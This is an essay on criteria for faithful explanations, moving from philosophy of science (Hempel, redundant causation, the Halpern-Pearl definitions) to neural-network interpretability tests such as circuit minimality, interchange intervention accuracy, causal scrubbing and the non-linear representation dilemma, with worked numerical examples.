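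The hidden-structure reply works better here than it did for the ink bottle. We can replace the false law with the true claim that, at low density, PV is within some small margin of nRT. This still implies a pressure close to the observed one, and anyone can write down the corrected premise and check it.

The causal theorist also objects that the law lets us calculate temperature from pressure as easily as pressure from temperature. On this view, the real explanation is that molecules hit the walls of the container, and hit them harder and more often when the gas is hotter. Simple versions of this account make false assumptions too, such as that molecules never collide with one another. Michael Strevens argues in *Depth* (2008) that such assumptions are harmless because they mark factors that make no difference to the result. In a thin gas, the pressure is almost the same whether or not the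 molecules collide. The idealised explanation fails for a dense gas because the size of the molecules and the forces between them affect the pressure.

### Four responses to a counterexample

Defenders of a criterion can **deny the case**, as Hempel did with paresis. Hempel also dismissed the flagpole and the irrelevant pills as practical questions about which explanations are useful, but this satisfied few later philosophers. A better denial makes clear which explanations must be given up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry suggests that statistical theories may not explain single events. Quantum mechanics would then explain why an atom has a certain probability of decaying, but not why it decayed. Similarly, syphilis would explain why a quarter of untreated patients get paresis, but doctors would be mistaken to say that it explains any one patient's disease.

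Defenders of a criterion can **find hidden structure** in a rejected explanation by supplying a premise it left unstated. This is a real repair in the gas law case, because the missing premise is available and testable. In the ink bottle case, the defender has at best an outline of the missing law and an expectation that science will fill it in. The response is weak if it would rescue a bad explanation just as easily.

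Philosophers can add a condition to a criterion. Sylvain Bromberger tried this for the problem of direction. The length of a pendulum's string explains its period, the time each swing takes. We can also calculate the length from the period, but the period doesn't explain the length. Bromberger required an explanation to rest on a true law containing "unless". "No pendulum swings with this period unless its string has this length" is true. "No pendulum has a string of this length unless it swings with this period" is false, because a pendulum of that length may be hanging still. Salmon reports that Paul Teller later showed that the proposal fails even for the cases it was designed to handle.

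Finally, they can **drop the condition**. Railton noticed that Hempel's central idea required both that an event fall under laws and that we should have expected it. A radioactive decay can meet the first requirement without meeting the second, so Railton kept only the first. Other philosophers would give up the laws. Mendel's principle that each of a parent's two gene variants has an even chance of being passed on has known exceptions, yet biologists constantly use it in explanations. James Woodward argues from such cases that a generalisation can explain without being a law, while Sandra Mitchell prefers to loosen the definition of a law.

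Adding a condition to a criterion can remove false acceptances but cannot make it accept an explanation it already rejects. Dropping a condition has the opposite effect. Hempel's statistical model made both kinds of error, so it needed both changes. Salmon dropped the requirement of high probability, which allowed syphilis to explain paresis even though few people with syphilis develop it. He also added a requirement of relevance, which ruled out explaining a man's failure to become pregnant by his taking birth control pills.

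## Redundant causes and the demand for necessity and minimality

The simplest way to check whether A is a cause of B is to ask whether B would have happened without A. Lawyers call this the but-for test. Plain minimality applies it to the parts of a circuit by requiring that removing any part change the circuit's output. The test gives wrong answers when two causes are present and either would have been enough on its own.

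### From AND to OR

Suppose we change the three-unit system so that Y is on when A *or* B is on. U still has no effect. All three units are on, so Y = 1. As before, ablating a unit means setting it to 0.

If we ablate only A or only B, the other keeps Y on. Ablating U changes nothing either, so no unit passes the but-for test, even though ablating A and B together turns Y off. Anyone who knew the design would say that A and B are both causes of Y and that each was enough, so the accepted explanation is {A, B}. The table compares it with {A}, which leaves out a cause, and {A, B, U}, which includes an idle unit.

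| Criterion (ideal value) | {A, B} | {A} | {A, B, U} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Comprehensiveness (1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit completeness, largest gap (0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Plain minimality, lowest score of any part (1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Subset-relative minimality, lowest score of any part (1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attribution completeness, sum of scores (1) | ½ + ½ + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | ⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓ = 1 |
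| IIA (100%) | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |

The important entries come from a few comparisons:

- **Circuit completeness** rejects {A} because of the subset K = {A}. Removing A leaves the circuit empty, with output 0, but the model still has B, so its output is 1.
- **Plain minimality** rejects {A, B} because F(A, B) − F(B) = 1 − 1 = 0. It accepts {A}, because F(A) − F(nothing) = 1.
- **Subset-relative minimality** accepts {A, B}. To test A, we first remove K = {B}, and then F(A) − F(nothing) = 1. The test of B works the same way. No choice of K makes U matter.
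- **IIA** compares the system with the models Y = A OR B, Y = A, and Y = A OR B OR U, over all inputs. The model Y = A is wrong whenever A is off and B is on, which is a quarter of the time.

Only plain minimality rejects the accepted explanation. Nothing in the system favours {A} over {B}, so a defender of minimality has no grounds for denying the case by insisting that {A} is the right answer.

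Plain minimality also conflicts with circuit completeness here. Suppose a circuit omits A or B. Removing all the circuit's units from both the circuit and the model reduces the circuit's output to 0, but the omitted unit keeps the model's output at 1. A complete circuit must therefore contain both units. But dropping either one from that circuit doesn't change its output, so no set of units is both complete and minimal in the plain sense.

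### A definition made for redundancy

Wang and colleagues introduce their lenient version of minimality with an example of redundant causes. They imagine a model with two identical chains of components, C₁ and C₂, that work in parallel and feed into an OR. Either chain alone performs as well as the whole model, but Wang and colleagues want an explanation to include both because the model uses both.

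Plain minimality would reject the pair, since breaking one chain leaves the other working. But if we remove C₂ before testing the components of C₁, each of them matters, because a chain with a missing component does nothing. The lenient definition fixes the problem by letting us remove a subset K, here C₂, before the test.

Lawyers make a similar repair with the NESS test, associated with the legal scholar Richard Wright, which defines a cause as a *necessary element of a sufficient set*. In the OR system, {A} is a sufficient set and A is a necessary element of it. Halpern's *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) shows that a version of this test agrees with a well-known formal definition of causes, under conditions that the standard examples meet.

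The lenient test still rejects U, but it accepts a part that did nothing on the input in question if that part would have mattered had something else been missing. Whether this is a mistake depends on the kind of redundancy.

### Two shots and two rocks

Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. In this case of overdetermination, the but-for test implies that neither shot killed him, but most people would say that both did.

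Now suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so his rock would have shattered the bottle if hers had not. Philosophers call this preemption. Again, neither throw passes the but-for test, but here people usually judge that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not.

If we record only who threw and whether the bottle broke, the rock case has the same structure as the shooting case, because in both the result occurs if at least one person acts. A criterion that uses only this information must treat the two cases alike. Subset-relative minimality, for instance, accepts Billy's throw as well as Suzy's, because Billy's throw makes a difference once we remove hers.

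To separate the cases, we need variables for what happened in between. Let ST and BT stand for Suzy's and Billy's throws, SH and BH for their rocks hitting the intact bottle, and BS for the bottle shattering:

```
SH = ST
BH = BT and not SH
BS = SH or BH
```

In the actual case, both children throw, so SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1.

### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causes based on equations like these in 2001, and updated it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, replaced it with a simpler one. Each version has three conditions for an event X = x to be a cause of an outcome:

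- **AC1.** X = x and the outcome both actually occur.
- **AC2.** The outcome depends on X in a suitable sense, which differs between versions.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies the other conditions. Without this, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping the cigarette and sneezing.

In the original version, we check AC2 as follows:

1. Divide the variables into a group Z, which contains X, and a group W, which contains the rest.
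2. Find values for W, which need not be the actual ones, and a different value for X, such that the outcome does not occur.
3. Keep those values for W and restore X to x. The outcome must occur, and must still occur if we return any of the variables in Z to their actual values.

In the case of the two shots, we can put the second shot in W and suppose it isn't fired. The man then dies if the first person shoots and survives otherwise, so the first shot is a cause. The same argument applies to the second shot.

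Suzy's throw is a cause for the same reason, since whether the bottle breaks depends on it if Billy doesn't throw. Billy's throw passes step 2 if we suppose that Suzy doesn't throw, but it fails step 3. When we return BH to its actual value of 0, Billy's rock doesn't hit, and the bottle doesn't break even though he throws.

The modified version lets us hold any variables W fixed, but only at their *actual* values. Changing X must then prevent the outcome. Step 3 becomes unnecessary, because restoring X reproduces what really happened.

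Suzy's throw is a cause because the bottle survives if we cancel her throw while holding BH at 0, so that Billy's rock doesn't hit. No similar test makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle if he doesn't throw. AC3, the minimality condition, also rules out "Suzy and Billy both threw" as the cause, since Suzy's throw counts as a cause by itself. In the case of the shots, the man survives only if we cancel both, so the cause is the pair, and Halpern calls each shot "part of a cause".

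| Case | Usual judgment | But-for test | Original definition | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both events needed (AND) | Each is a cause | Each | Each | Each |
| Two simultaneous shots (OR) | Each is a cause | Neither | Each | Only the pair |
| Suzy's rock arrives first | Suzy's throw only | Neither | Suzy's throw | Suzy's throw |

The original definition is closer to ordinary speech about the shots, but the modified one has the advantage of distinguishing AND from OR. Halpern changed the definition mainly because the original accepts some false causes by setting variables to values they did not actually have. Suppose a prisoner dies if A loads a gun and B fires it, or if C loads and fires another gun. A loads, B does not fire, and C shoots the prisoner. Under the original definition, A's loading is a cause of the death, because we may imagine that B fired and C did not.

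The 2005 update dealt with that example but not another, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned. Both older versions count the antidote as a cause of the drinker's survival. Under the modified version, the antidote is only part of a cause, together with the assassin's decision not to use poison.

The modified definition is sensitive to the choice of variables. In Halpern's example of overdetermination, there is lightning and a dropped match, and either would have been enough to start a forest fire. If we add variables for "lightning only", "match only" and "both", the lightning becomes a cause by itself, because if we hold "lightning only" and "match only" at 0 and cancel the lightning, "both" turns off and there is no fire. If we add just the "match only" variable, the lightning is a cause and the match isn't even part of one. Halpern considers this sensitivity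 a strength, since the variables in a model reflect what we care about. But two people could then disagree about the causes of a network's output only because one describes the network in terms of neurons and the other in terms of layers.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, by Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), has a more practical case of preemption. A bank checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan and is refused. If she were a man, the bank would check her score and refuse her. If her credit were good, the bank would still refuse her without checking it. Neither change alone gets her the loan, so neither her gender nor her credit counts as a cause under the but-for test, although her gender is plainly the reason she was refused.

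The outright rejection corresponds to Suzy's rock, and the credit check that Alice would have failed, but that never took place, corresponds to Billy's. If we hold fixed that Alice did not fail a check, changing her gender gets her the loan.

Deciding what to hold fixed is difficult because the number of possible sets of variables grows exponentially with the number of variables. Urbaniak and colleagues sample these sets and average the results into a score. On a simulated model that included overdetermination and preemption, the scores agreed with the exact method in all ten checks. Sampling could still miss a dependence that appears in only a few sets.

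### Redundant parts in neural networks

Researchers who study neural networks often use a version of the but-for test called activation patching. They make an interchange intervention on one component, using a source input slightly different from the original, and measure how much the output changes. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that this method systematically misses redundant causes.

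For example, suppose a neuron has a baseline input of −2, two other neurons each add 4 to that input, and its output is the logistic function of the total. The output is 0.998 with both of the other neurons on, 0.881 with one, and 0.119 with neither. Ablating either one alone lowers the output by only 0.12, but ablating both lowers it by 0.88. A researcher who keeps only components with an effect above 0.2 would discard both.

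Influence in a network comes in degrees, but as Mueller points out, researchers usually turn the degrees into a yes or no by setting a cutoff. When they do, puzzles about all-or-nothing causes still apply.

Preemption occurs in real language models, where some components take over when others stop working. Mueller expects simple ablation to reveal the active component, and to reveal its backup only once the active one is gone. But if the backup compensates perfectly, ablating the active component doesn't change the output, just as cancelling Suzy's throw doesn't save the bottle, so the researcher also has to stop the backup from responding. Wang and colleagues do this with "path patching", which changes an attention head's direct contribution to the output without letting the change pass through other heads. This resembles holding BH at 0 in the modified Halpern-Pearl definition.

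Mueller suggests searching for combinations of components, and switching on components that are off as well as ablating those that are on. In the OR system with both inputs off, switching on A turns on Y. In the AND system with both inputs off, switching on A does nothing, but ablating A when both inputs are on turns Y off, so each test can reveal causes that the other misses. However, if passing either test is enough to count as a cause, inactive backups count too.

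Mueller argues that missing even a few components matters, however many there are to search, because some kinds of behaviour may be more redundant than others, so the gaps would be systematic. It is less clear how often exact overdetermination occurs. Mueller knew of no demonstrated case in a large language model in 2024, and noted that redundant components usually add to one another's effects, so each has some measurable effect of its own. Wang and colleagues also think training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant modules, although components are more likely to look redundant on a narrow range of inputs.

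Requiring every part of an explanation to affect the output can cause false rejections even without redundancy. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. So the boulder fails the but-for test for survival, even though we need it to explain why the hiker ducked.

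Mueller found something similar in Pythia 70M, a small language model. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists included an internal feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that explained how the model computed this feature. Mueller then measured effects on the feature instead of on the output, and found a chain of features earlier in the model, from detectors of specific numbers to detectors of number sequences and then of increasing sequences. The new circuit also contained less useful features, such as some that respond to citations, so dropping the requirement altogether would make explanations very long.

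### Four kinds of minimality

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four conditions that go by the name of minimality. Each applies to a circuit C that is faithful according to some chosen test:

- C is **quasi-minimal** if removing at least one of its components makes it unfaithful.
- C is **locally minimal** if removing *any* one component makes it unfaithful.
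- C is **subset-minimal** if no smaller circuit inside C is faithful.
- C is **cardinally minimal** if no faithful circuit anywhere in the model has fewer components.

Their example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. The output is the XOR of all six, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1:

```
v1 = x2
v2 = v3 = x1
v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2
v6 = x2 XOR x2 = 0
```

Two equal signals cancel under XOR, so v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and the network outputs x₂. A circuit is faithful here if it outputs x₂ on all four possible inputs.

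| Circuit | Strongest condition it meets | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All six components | Quasi-minimal | Removing v1 breaks it, but removing v6 does not |
| v1, v2, v3 | Locally minimal | Any single removal breaks it, but removing v2 and v3 together does not |
| v2, v4 | Subset-minimal | x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) = x₂, and neither works alone |
| v1 | Cardinally minimal | It equals x₂, and no smaller circuit does |

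Hadad and colleagues use the circuit v1 to v5 to illustrate quasi-minimality, but it is also locally minimal. It is a reasonable answer if we ask which components make a difference, because removing any of the five from the full network changes the output on some input. Subset-minimality and cardinal minimality both reject it. If we want the simplest part of the network that computes x₂, the natural answer is v1, and only cardinal minimality accepts v1 and nothing else. Subset-minimality also accepts v2 with v4, an odd combination of one signal from each of two cancelling pairs.

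Local minimality and subset-minimality differ here because adding a component can make a faithful circuit unfaithful, as adding v2 to v1 does. Where this never happens, the two conditions are equivalent. If some smaller circuit inside C were faithful, we could add components back until only one was missing, and the result would still be faithful, so C would not be locally minimal.

In the OR system with A and B both on, all four conditions accept {A} but reject {A, B}, because neither unit is indispensable. If a circuit has to match the model on every input, however, {A} is no longer faithful, since it gives the wrong output when A is off and B is on. All four conditions then accept {A, B}. Testing on more varied inputs can therefore prevent the false rejection without changing the definition of minimality.

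Hadad and colleagues' experiments show how much the range of inputs can matter. On a handwritten-digit classifier, circuits selected by testing sampled inputs averaged 12.6 neurons, but only about 19 per cent of these circuits stayed accurate throughout a small region around those inputs. Circuits proven accurate throughout the region averaged 15.8 neurons.

Adding more inputs doesn't help with Wang and colleagues' two identical chains, because both chains respond the same way to every input. One chain is always enough, so all four conditions reject the pair. We need subset-relative minimality to accept it.

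Another result from Hadad and colleagues helps explain why definitions that all require minimality disagree. They call a set of components a "blocking set" if no circuit that excludes all of them is faithful. When adding components never breaks a circuit, the smallest faithful circuit is the smallest set that shares a member with every blocking set. In the OR system with both inputs on, the smallest blocking set is {A, B}, and the smallest circuits are {A} and {B}. In the AND system, the smallest blocking sets are {A} and {B}, and the smallest circuit is {A, B}. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition identifies the pair as the cause in the OR system because it defines a cause as the smallest change that would prevent the outcome. Someone who looks for the smallest set that produces the outcome will name only one unit.

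### The case for naming one cause

The view that one sufficient cause is explanation enough has support from the same researchers who developed the definitions of causes. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, define an explanation relative to the situations that a person considers possible. X = x explains an outcome if:

- **EX1.** The outcome occurs in all of these situations.
- **EX2.** In every one where X = x is true, it is a sufficient cause of the outcome (a cause, perhaps with irrelevant events added).
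- **EX3.** No smaller part of X = x meets EX2.
- **EX4.** X = x is true in some of these situations and false in others, so the person doesn't already know it.

Suppose two arsonists are the only suspects for a forest fire. Either one's match would have been enough to start it, and we don't know whether one or both of them dropped a match. "The first arsonist dropped a match" is an explanation, and so is the same claim about the second. *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach* (2013) notes that "both arsonists dropped matches" is not an explanation, because it violates the minimality condition, EX3.

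The exclusion is more striking under the modified definition of causes. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) consider rocks that hit the bottle at the same time. The two throws together are the cause of its shattering, but for someone who didn't know who had thrown, minimality prevents the two together from being an explanation. But the explanation has to mention both throws if the observer knows that Suzy threw but not whether Billy did or whose rock would have arrived first, because neither throw is then a cause in every situation where it occurs.

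Halpern and Pearl point out that if the fire had needed both matches, naming one arsonist would only make us look for the accomplice. When one match was enough, naming either arsonist explains why the forest burned. Similarly, {A} fully explains why Y is on, and adding B makes the explanation longer without making Y any less surprising.

This is a good argument about what to tell someone puzzled by the fire, but it is weaker for other purposes. Police who stop after one arrest will miss a culprit, and an engineer who tries to turn off Y by disabling only A will fail.

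Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, reject the minimality clause and derive the usual virtues of explanations from the way people communicate. If Alice has visited both sunny Rome and a tanning salon, each visit is a cause of her tan, and she can truthfully mention either. Which one she should mention depends on what her listener already knows. On this account, a shorter explanation can be more useful, but including a second cause doesn't make an explanation false.

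As with a highlighted phrase, whether {A} is faithful depends on the claim that comes with it. It is true that A was enough to turn Y on, but not that A is the only cause of Y. Researchers who present a circuit as a complete account of a mechanism are making the stronger claim, so their circuit has to include B.

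## Causal abstraction and its variants

Sufficiency and minimality test an explanation's choice of parts, while causal abstraction also tests its claims about what those parts compute. The full definition requires the simple model H and the detailed system L to agree on all of H's variables after every intervention that has a translation. Nobody can check this directly for a large network, so researchers use tests that relax the definition in different ways.

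Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev compared three of these tests in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. They found that each test accepts some explanations that another rejects, so the tests can't all be correct criteria for faithfulness.

### Three practical tests

#### Comparing outputs after a swap

Suppose that, under H, a group of neurons stores whether two shapes match. An interchange intervention can test this even if we don't know how the neurons encode the answer. We make the swap in both L and H with the same source and base inputs, so the two interventions correspond automatically.

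Checking the result is harder, because we would need the alignment map τ to find out whether L's internal activity still agrees with H's variables. Geiger and colleagues avoid needing τ by comparing only the final outputs, which L and H express in the same form. This comparison gives the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

#### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a test that intervenes on L alone. It uses H only to work out which changes to L should make no difference, then makes as many of those changes as possible at once.

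In one of Redwood Research's examples, the input is a list of three numbers, and the explanation concerns four parts of a network. A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second number, and D combines the two answers with an OR. C and the third number supposedly don't matter. If the input is (5, 6, 7), the test works roughly like this:

1. Choose a random input on which A should give the same answer, such as (8, 0, 4), and compute A from its first number.
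2. A isn't supposed to use the other two numbers, so take those from a different random input.
3. Compute B in the same way, using a new input whose second number is greater than 3.
4. Compute C from any random input.
5. Feed the results into D. Repeat this many times and compare the network's average performance with its normal average.

Giving A, B and C their own inputs requires separate copies of whatever comes before them. Causal scrubbing therefore expands L's graph into a tree, with a new copy of the input for each path to the output. Jenner and colleagues illustrate this with a different network, in which the paths are A–B–D, A–B–C–D and A–C–D. With ordinary swaps, D can depend on at most two inputs, because replacing both B and C cuts off A's influence. In the tree, D can depend on three, because it can receive B's value on one input while C receives B's value on a second and A's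 value on a third.

Causal scrubbing's tree produces combinations of activity that ordinary interventions never produce, so the test may reject an explanation that satisfies full causal abstraction. The test can also be slow, since the number of paths may grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. A commenter on the comparison thought the tree made the test more expressive rather than stricter. The tree lets researchers state that a component matters to one later component but not to another.

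#### Local consistency

Jenner had earlier proposed "locally consistent abstraction", which checks the explanation one step at a time. For each variable in H, let p be the values of the parts of L that feed directly into the corresponding part. If f_L and f_H are the rules that L and H use for this step, the test requires

τ(f_L(p)) = f_H(τ(p))

Computing one step in the low-level model L and then mapping the result to the high-level model H must give the same result as mapping to H first and computing the step there. This test needs an explicit alignment map, which researchers would usually learn from data. The map must leave the final output unchanged, because otherwise it could send every output to the same value and H would have nothing to explain.

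If the equation held for all possible activity, H would be a full causal abstraction of L. In practice, researchers check it only on activity that real inputs produce, and they don't follow a swap beyond the next step. The table shows how much these two restrictions matter.

| Explanation | Full causal abstraction | IIA | Causal scrubbing | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit account of a 64-bit pendulum simulation | Very large error | Very large error | Very large error | Small error |
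| Names one of two averaged duplicates | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Often accepts |
| Includes an invented mechanism that doesn't affect the output | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Every part only stores its inputs | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

### Doubtful rejections

#### The pendulum

A double pendulum is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Its motion is chaotic, meaning tiny differences in its position quickly become large ones. In an example from Jenner and colleagues, L simulates a double pendulum with 64-bit numbers, and the explanation H is the same computation with 32-bit numbers. H is right about every step except for some rounding, and its error under local consistency is small. But if the simulation runs long enough, H counts as completely wrong under IIA and causal scrubbing.

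A 32-bit number is accurate to about seven digits. If an error of one part in ten million grew tenfold every second, then after seven seconds it would be as large as the pendulum's whole motion.

H is useless for predicting where the simulated pendulum will be after a minute, so the tests correctly reject it for that purpose. But H seems nearly perfect as an account of how L works. Two runs of L would diverge just as much if their starting positions differed in the eighth digit, and nobody would conclude that they came from different programs.

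Local consistency avoids this false rejection because it adds up the errors from separate steps without compounding them. But it can't distinguish harmless rounding from a small mistake that changes the final answer.

#### The averaged duplicates

Suppose a network has two identical mechanisms, A and B, that each copy the input, and its output Y is their average, (A + B)/2. An explanation that mentions only A, with Y = A, gives the correct output for every input.

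To calculate IIA, we might use 0 as the base input and 1 as the source. After we swap in A's value from the source, H predicts an output of 1. But B is still 0, so the network's output is ½, and the explanation fails. Causal scrubbing rejects the explanation too, because it gives B a random input on the assumption that B doesn't matter.

The local test accepts the explanation if we compute A and B from the same input, because they are then always equal and their average is A. It rejects the explanation if we compute them from separate inputs. Jenner and colleagues allow both ways of sampling, and say only that the local test will "often" accept such explanations.

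As in cases of overdetermination, the right verdict depends on what the explanation claims. An engineer who expects to control Y by changing A will get only half the expected effect, so the explanation is wrong about interventions. Jenner is less sure it is wrong if we care only about what happens on actual inputs. In that case, it isn't obvious in what sense the second copy is "important for the output".

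#### Total cholesterol

Exact causal abstraction also excludes some variables that scientists use. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of total cholesterol, the sum of HDL and LDL. HDL lowers the risk of heart disease and LDL raises it, so two people with the same total can have different risks. The exact definition allows two detailed states to share one value in the simple model only if they have the same downstream effects, so no exact abstraction can use total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease.

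This objection to total cholesterol has some merit, because the instruction "raise total cholesterol by ten points" is ambiguous. But the same condition rules out most methods of compressing data, which deliberately throw away detail. Xia and Bareinboim propose "projected abstractions", in which setting a simple variable means choosing at random among the detailed states it covers.

An example with three insurance plans illustrates the problem. Two of the plans are cheap, but one of these gets 90 per cent of claims approved and the other only 10 per cent. One company sells the better cheap plan four times as often as the worse one, and a second company does the reverse. If we weight the plans by each company's sales, a cheap plan gives the first company's customers a 74 per cent chance of having a claim approved, and the second company's customers only 26 per cent. This weighting lets us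 talk about the effect of "a cheap plan", but the figures hold only while the companies keep selling the plans in those proportions.

### Wrong explanations that pass

#### Invented mechanisms

IIA and causal scrubbing compare only outputs, so they can't detect invented mechanisms that don't affect the output. In the extreme case where L always gives the same output, H can contain any mechanism. Jenner and colleagues suggest that preferring simpler explanations might exclude these, but don't know whether this would fully solve the problem. Full causal abstraction and local consistency reject invented mechanisms because they also compare internal variables.

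Early versions of interchange interventions could also accept false explanations, because they changed only one variable at a time. Suppose a network has five identical units that each compute whether a number x is between 5 and 10, and the output is their majority vote. A false explanation that passes would be that two units test whether x is at least 5, two test whether it is at most 10, one tests both, and the output is on when at least four units are on.

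No swap of a single unit reveals the mistake. If x = 7, all five units are on in both the network and the explanation, and changing one leaves four on, so both outputs stay on. If x is outside the range, the explanation has two units on. Changing one raises this to three at most, so its output stays off, as does the network's.

With x = 7 as the base and x = 1 as the source, swapping the two units that supposedly check whether x is at least 5 is enough to make the explanation fail. The network still has three units on and its output stays on, but the explanation predicts that the output will turn off. The latest versions of all these tests allow several simultaneous changes and reject examples of this kind.

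#### The do-nothing explanation

Causal scrubbing always accepts one explanation that the other tests reject. In this explanation, H has a node for every part of L, and each node just stores everything it receives. Under H, therefore, every detail of every input matters. No other input agrees with the original in every detail, so causal scrubbing changes nothing and the network performs exactly as before.

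The do-nothing explanation is false as a description of L's computation, since real networks do more than store their inputs. But Redwood Research points out that causal scrubbing tests only a weaker claim, about which inputs a part treats as equivalent. The explanation is too uninformative to fail this test, since it doesn't claim that any two inputs are equivalent.

#### Scores that are too good

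Causal scrubbing compares averages over many inputs, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Scrubbing can also make a network perform better than it does unscrubbed. Suppose a network has to guess one bit that it can't compute. In easy rounds, a right answer scores 2 and a wrong one scores −1. In hard rounds, a right answer scores 10 and a wrong one scores −20. Answering "don't know" always scores 0. The best strategy is to guess in easy rounds and answer "don't know" in hard ones, which scores 0.25 on average if half the rounds are easy.

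A false explanation of the network is that it guesses in easy rounds and knows the right answer in hard rounds. To test this on a hard round whose answer is 1, causal scrubbing picks another input for which the explanation predicts an output of 1. Half the time, this input is a hard round, and the network answers "don't know". The other half, it is an easy round in which the network guesses 1. Causal scrubbing scores that guess as a correct answer to the original hard round, worth 10 points, so the average score on hard rounds rises from 0 to 5. The average score on easy rounds falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the overall average rises to about 2.6.

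A researcher who measured only how much of the performance survived would judge this false explanation excellent. Requiring the new average to equal the old one would catch the mistake here, but not if the explanation also contained a second error that lowered the score by as much as the first raised it.

Redwood Research describes a more realistic version of the problem. A network may use a rule of thumb that doesn't always apply, and other components that suppress it when necessary. On inputs where the rule works, the suppressing components only do harm, so an explanation that ignores them will overestimate how much the rule contributes.

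### Two inputs that are always equal

Even the full definition can accept a wrong explanation if the inputs are too limited. Consider a system L with inputs X1 and X2, in which every later variable copies an earlier one:

```
L:   X1 --> X3 --> X5
     X2 --> X4

H:   Y1 --> Y2 --> Y3
```

Suppose the only possible inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). X1 causes the output X5, and X2 has no effect on it. But we now align Y1 with X2, Y2 with X3 and Y3 with X5, so H wrongly implies that X2 causes the output.

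When both inputs are 0, all of L's variables are 0, which translates to (0, 0, 0) in H. Since Y1 = 0, H also predicts (0, 0, 0). When both inputs are 1, the translated result and H's prediction are both (1, 1, 1).

Interventions on the middle variable don't reveal the mistake either. If both inputs are 0 and we set X3 to 1, L's variables become (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). The translation keeps only X2, X3 and X5, which gives (0, 1, 1). Setting Y2 to 1 in H also gives (0, 1, 1). The results also match for the other input and for setting the middle variable to 0, so H counts as a causal abstraction of L.

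The mistake appears once we allow the input (1, 0). L then outputs 1, but H uses only X2, which is 0, and so predicts 0.

H attributes the output to the wrong variable even when the inputs are equal, so its problem is more than a failure to generalise to (1, 0). That failure alone wouldn't single out H as a bad explanation, because every causal model depends on assumptions about its inputs. For any correct explanation and any set of inputs, we can invent a system that matches the explanation on those inputs but behaves differently on a new one.

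Another reply is to add an explicit condition to H, "valid when X1 = X2". This seems sensible, since many useful explanations hold only for typical inputs. With the condition, all of H's predictions are correct. But X2 still doesn't cause the output, so H is still wrong about the mechanism.

Practical tests have the same limitation. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that are perfectly correlated in the data. If every negative film review in a dataset were also short, for example, the method couldn't distinguish a detector of negative reviews from a detector of short ones. Here researchers can address the problem by testing on more varied inputs, but they first have to notice which features always occur together.

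### Any network, any algorithm

The alignment map poses a more serious problem. Early tests matched each variable in H with its own group of neurons, but trained networks often spread a variable across many neurons that also carry other information. Researchers therefore started translating a layer's activity into new coordinates, swapping some of those coordinates between two runs, and translating back. The translation must be reversible so that it loses no information, but the definition of causal abstraction does not limit how complicated it can be.

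Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit the test is empty. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activity.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activity that would produce it.
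4. The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the same task as the network is a causal abstraction of it under some alignment map. The result covers the interventions researchers use in practice, which use values from real inputs, including values that arise after earlier swaps.

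The second and third assumptions suggest why the theorem is true. Since every input produces distinct network activity, a complicated enough map can assign that activity whatever value the algorithm's variable would have on that input. After a swap, the map has to turn the new combination of values back into network activity. Some activity produces the output the algorithm requires, so the map can return that activity.

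#### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity on several networks. One of their tasks resembles the one about Mary and John, in which a language model has to name the person who receives something. For this task, they tested an algorithm that determines whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and then uses the order to choose a name.

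They tried to match this algorithm to Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a complicated non-linear map, IIA reached 100 per cent on randomly initialised models of every size, before any training. These models couldn't do the task, let alone use this algorithm for it. Linear maps got close to a perfect score only on fully trained models.

The test was also misleading about where a network stores information. When the task was to compare two pairs of items, linear maps matched the algorithm much better in the first two layers of a small trained network than in the third, but with non-linear maps IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. Even when the network had random weights, IIA exceeded 80 per cent with the most complicated map.

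One algorithm for the same task stores the whole first item and uses it later to compute the answer. Its IIA stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map, about what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no task. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map wasn't powerful enough, because the network does seem to retain the first item.

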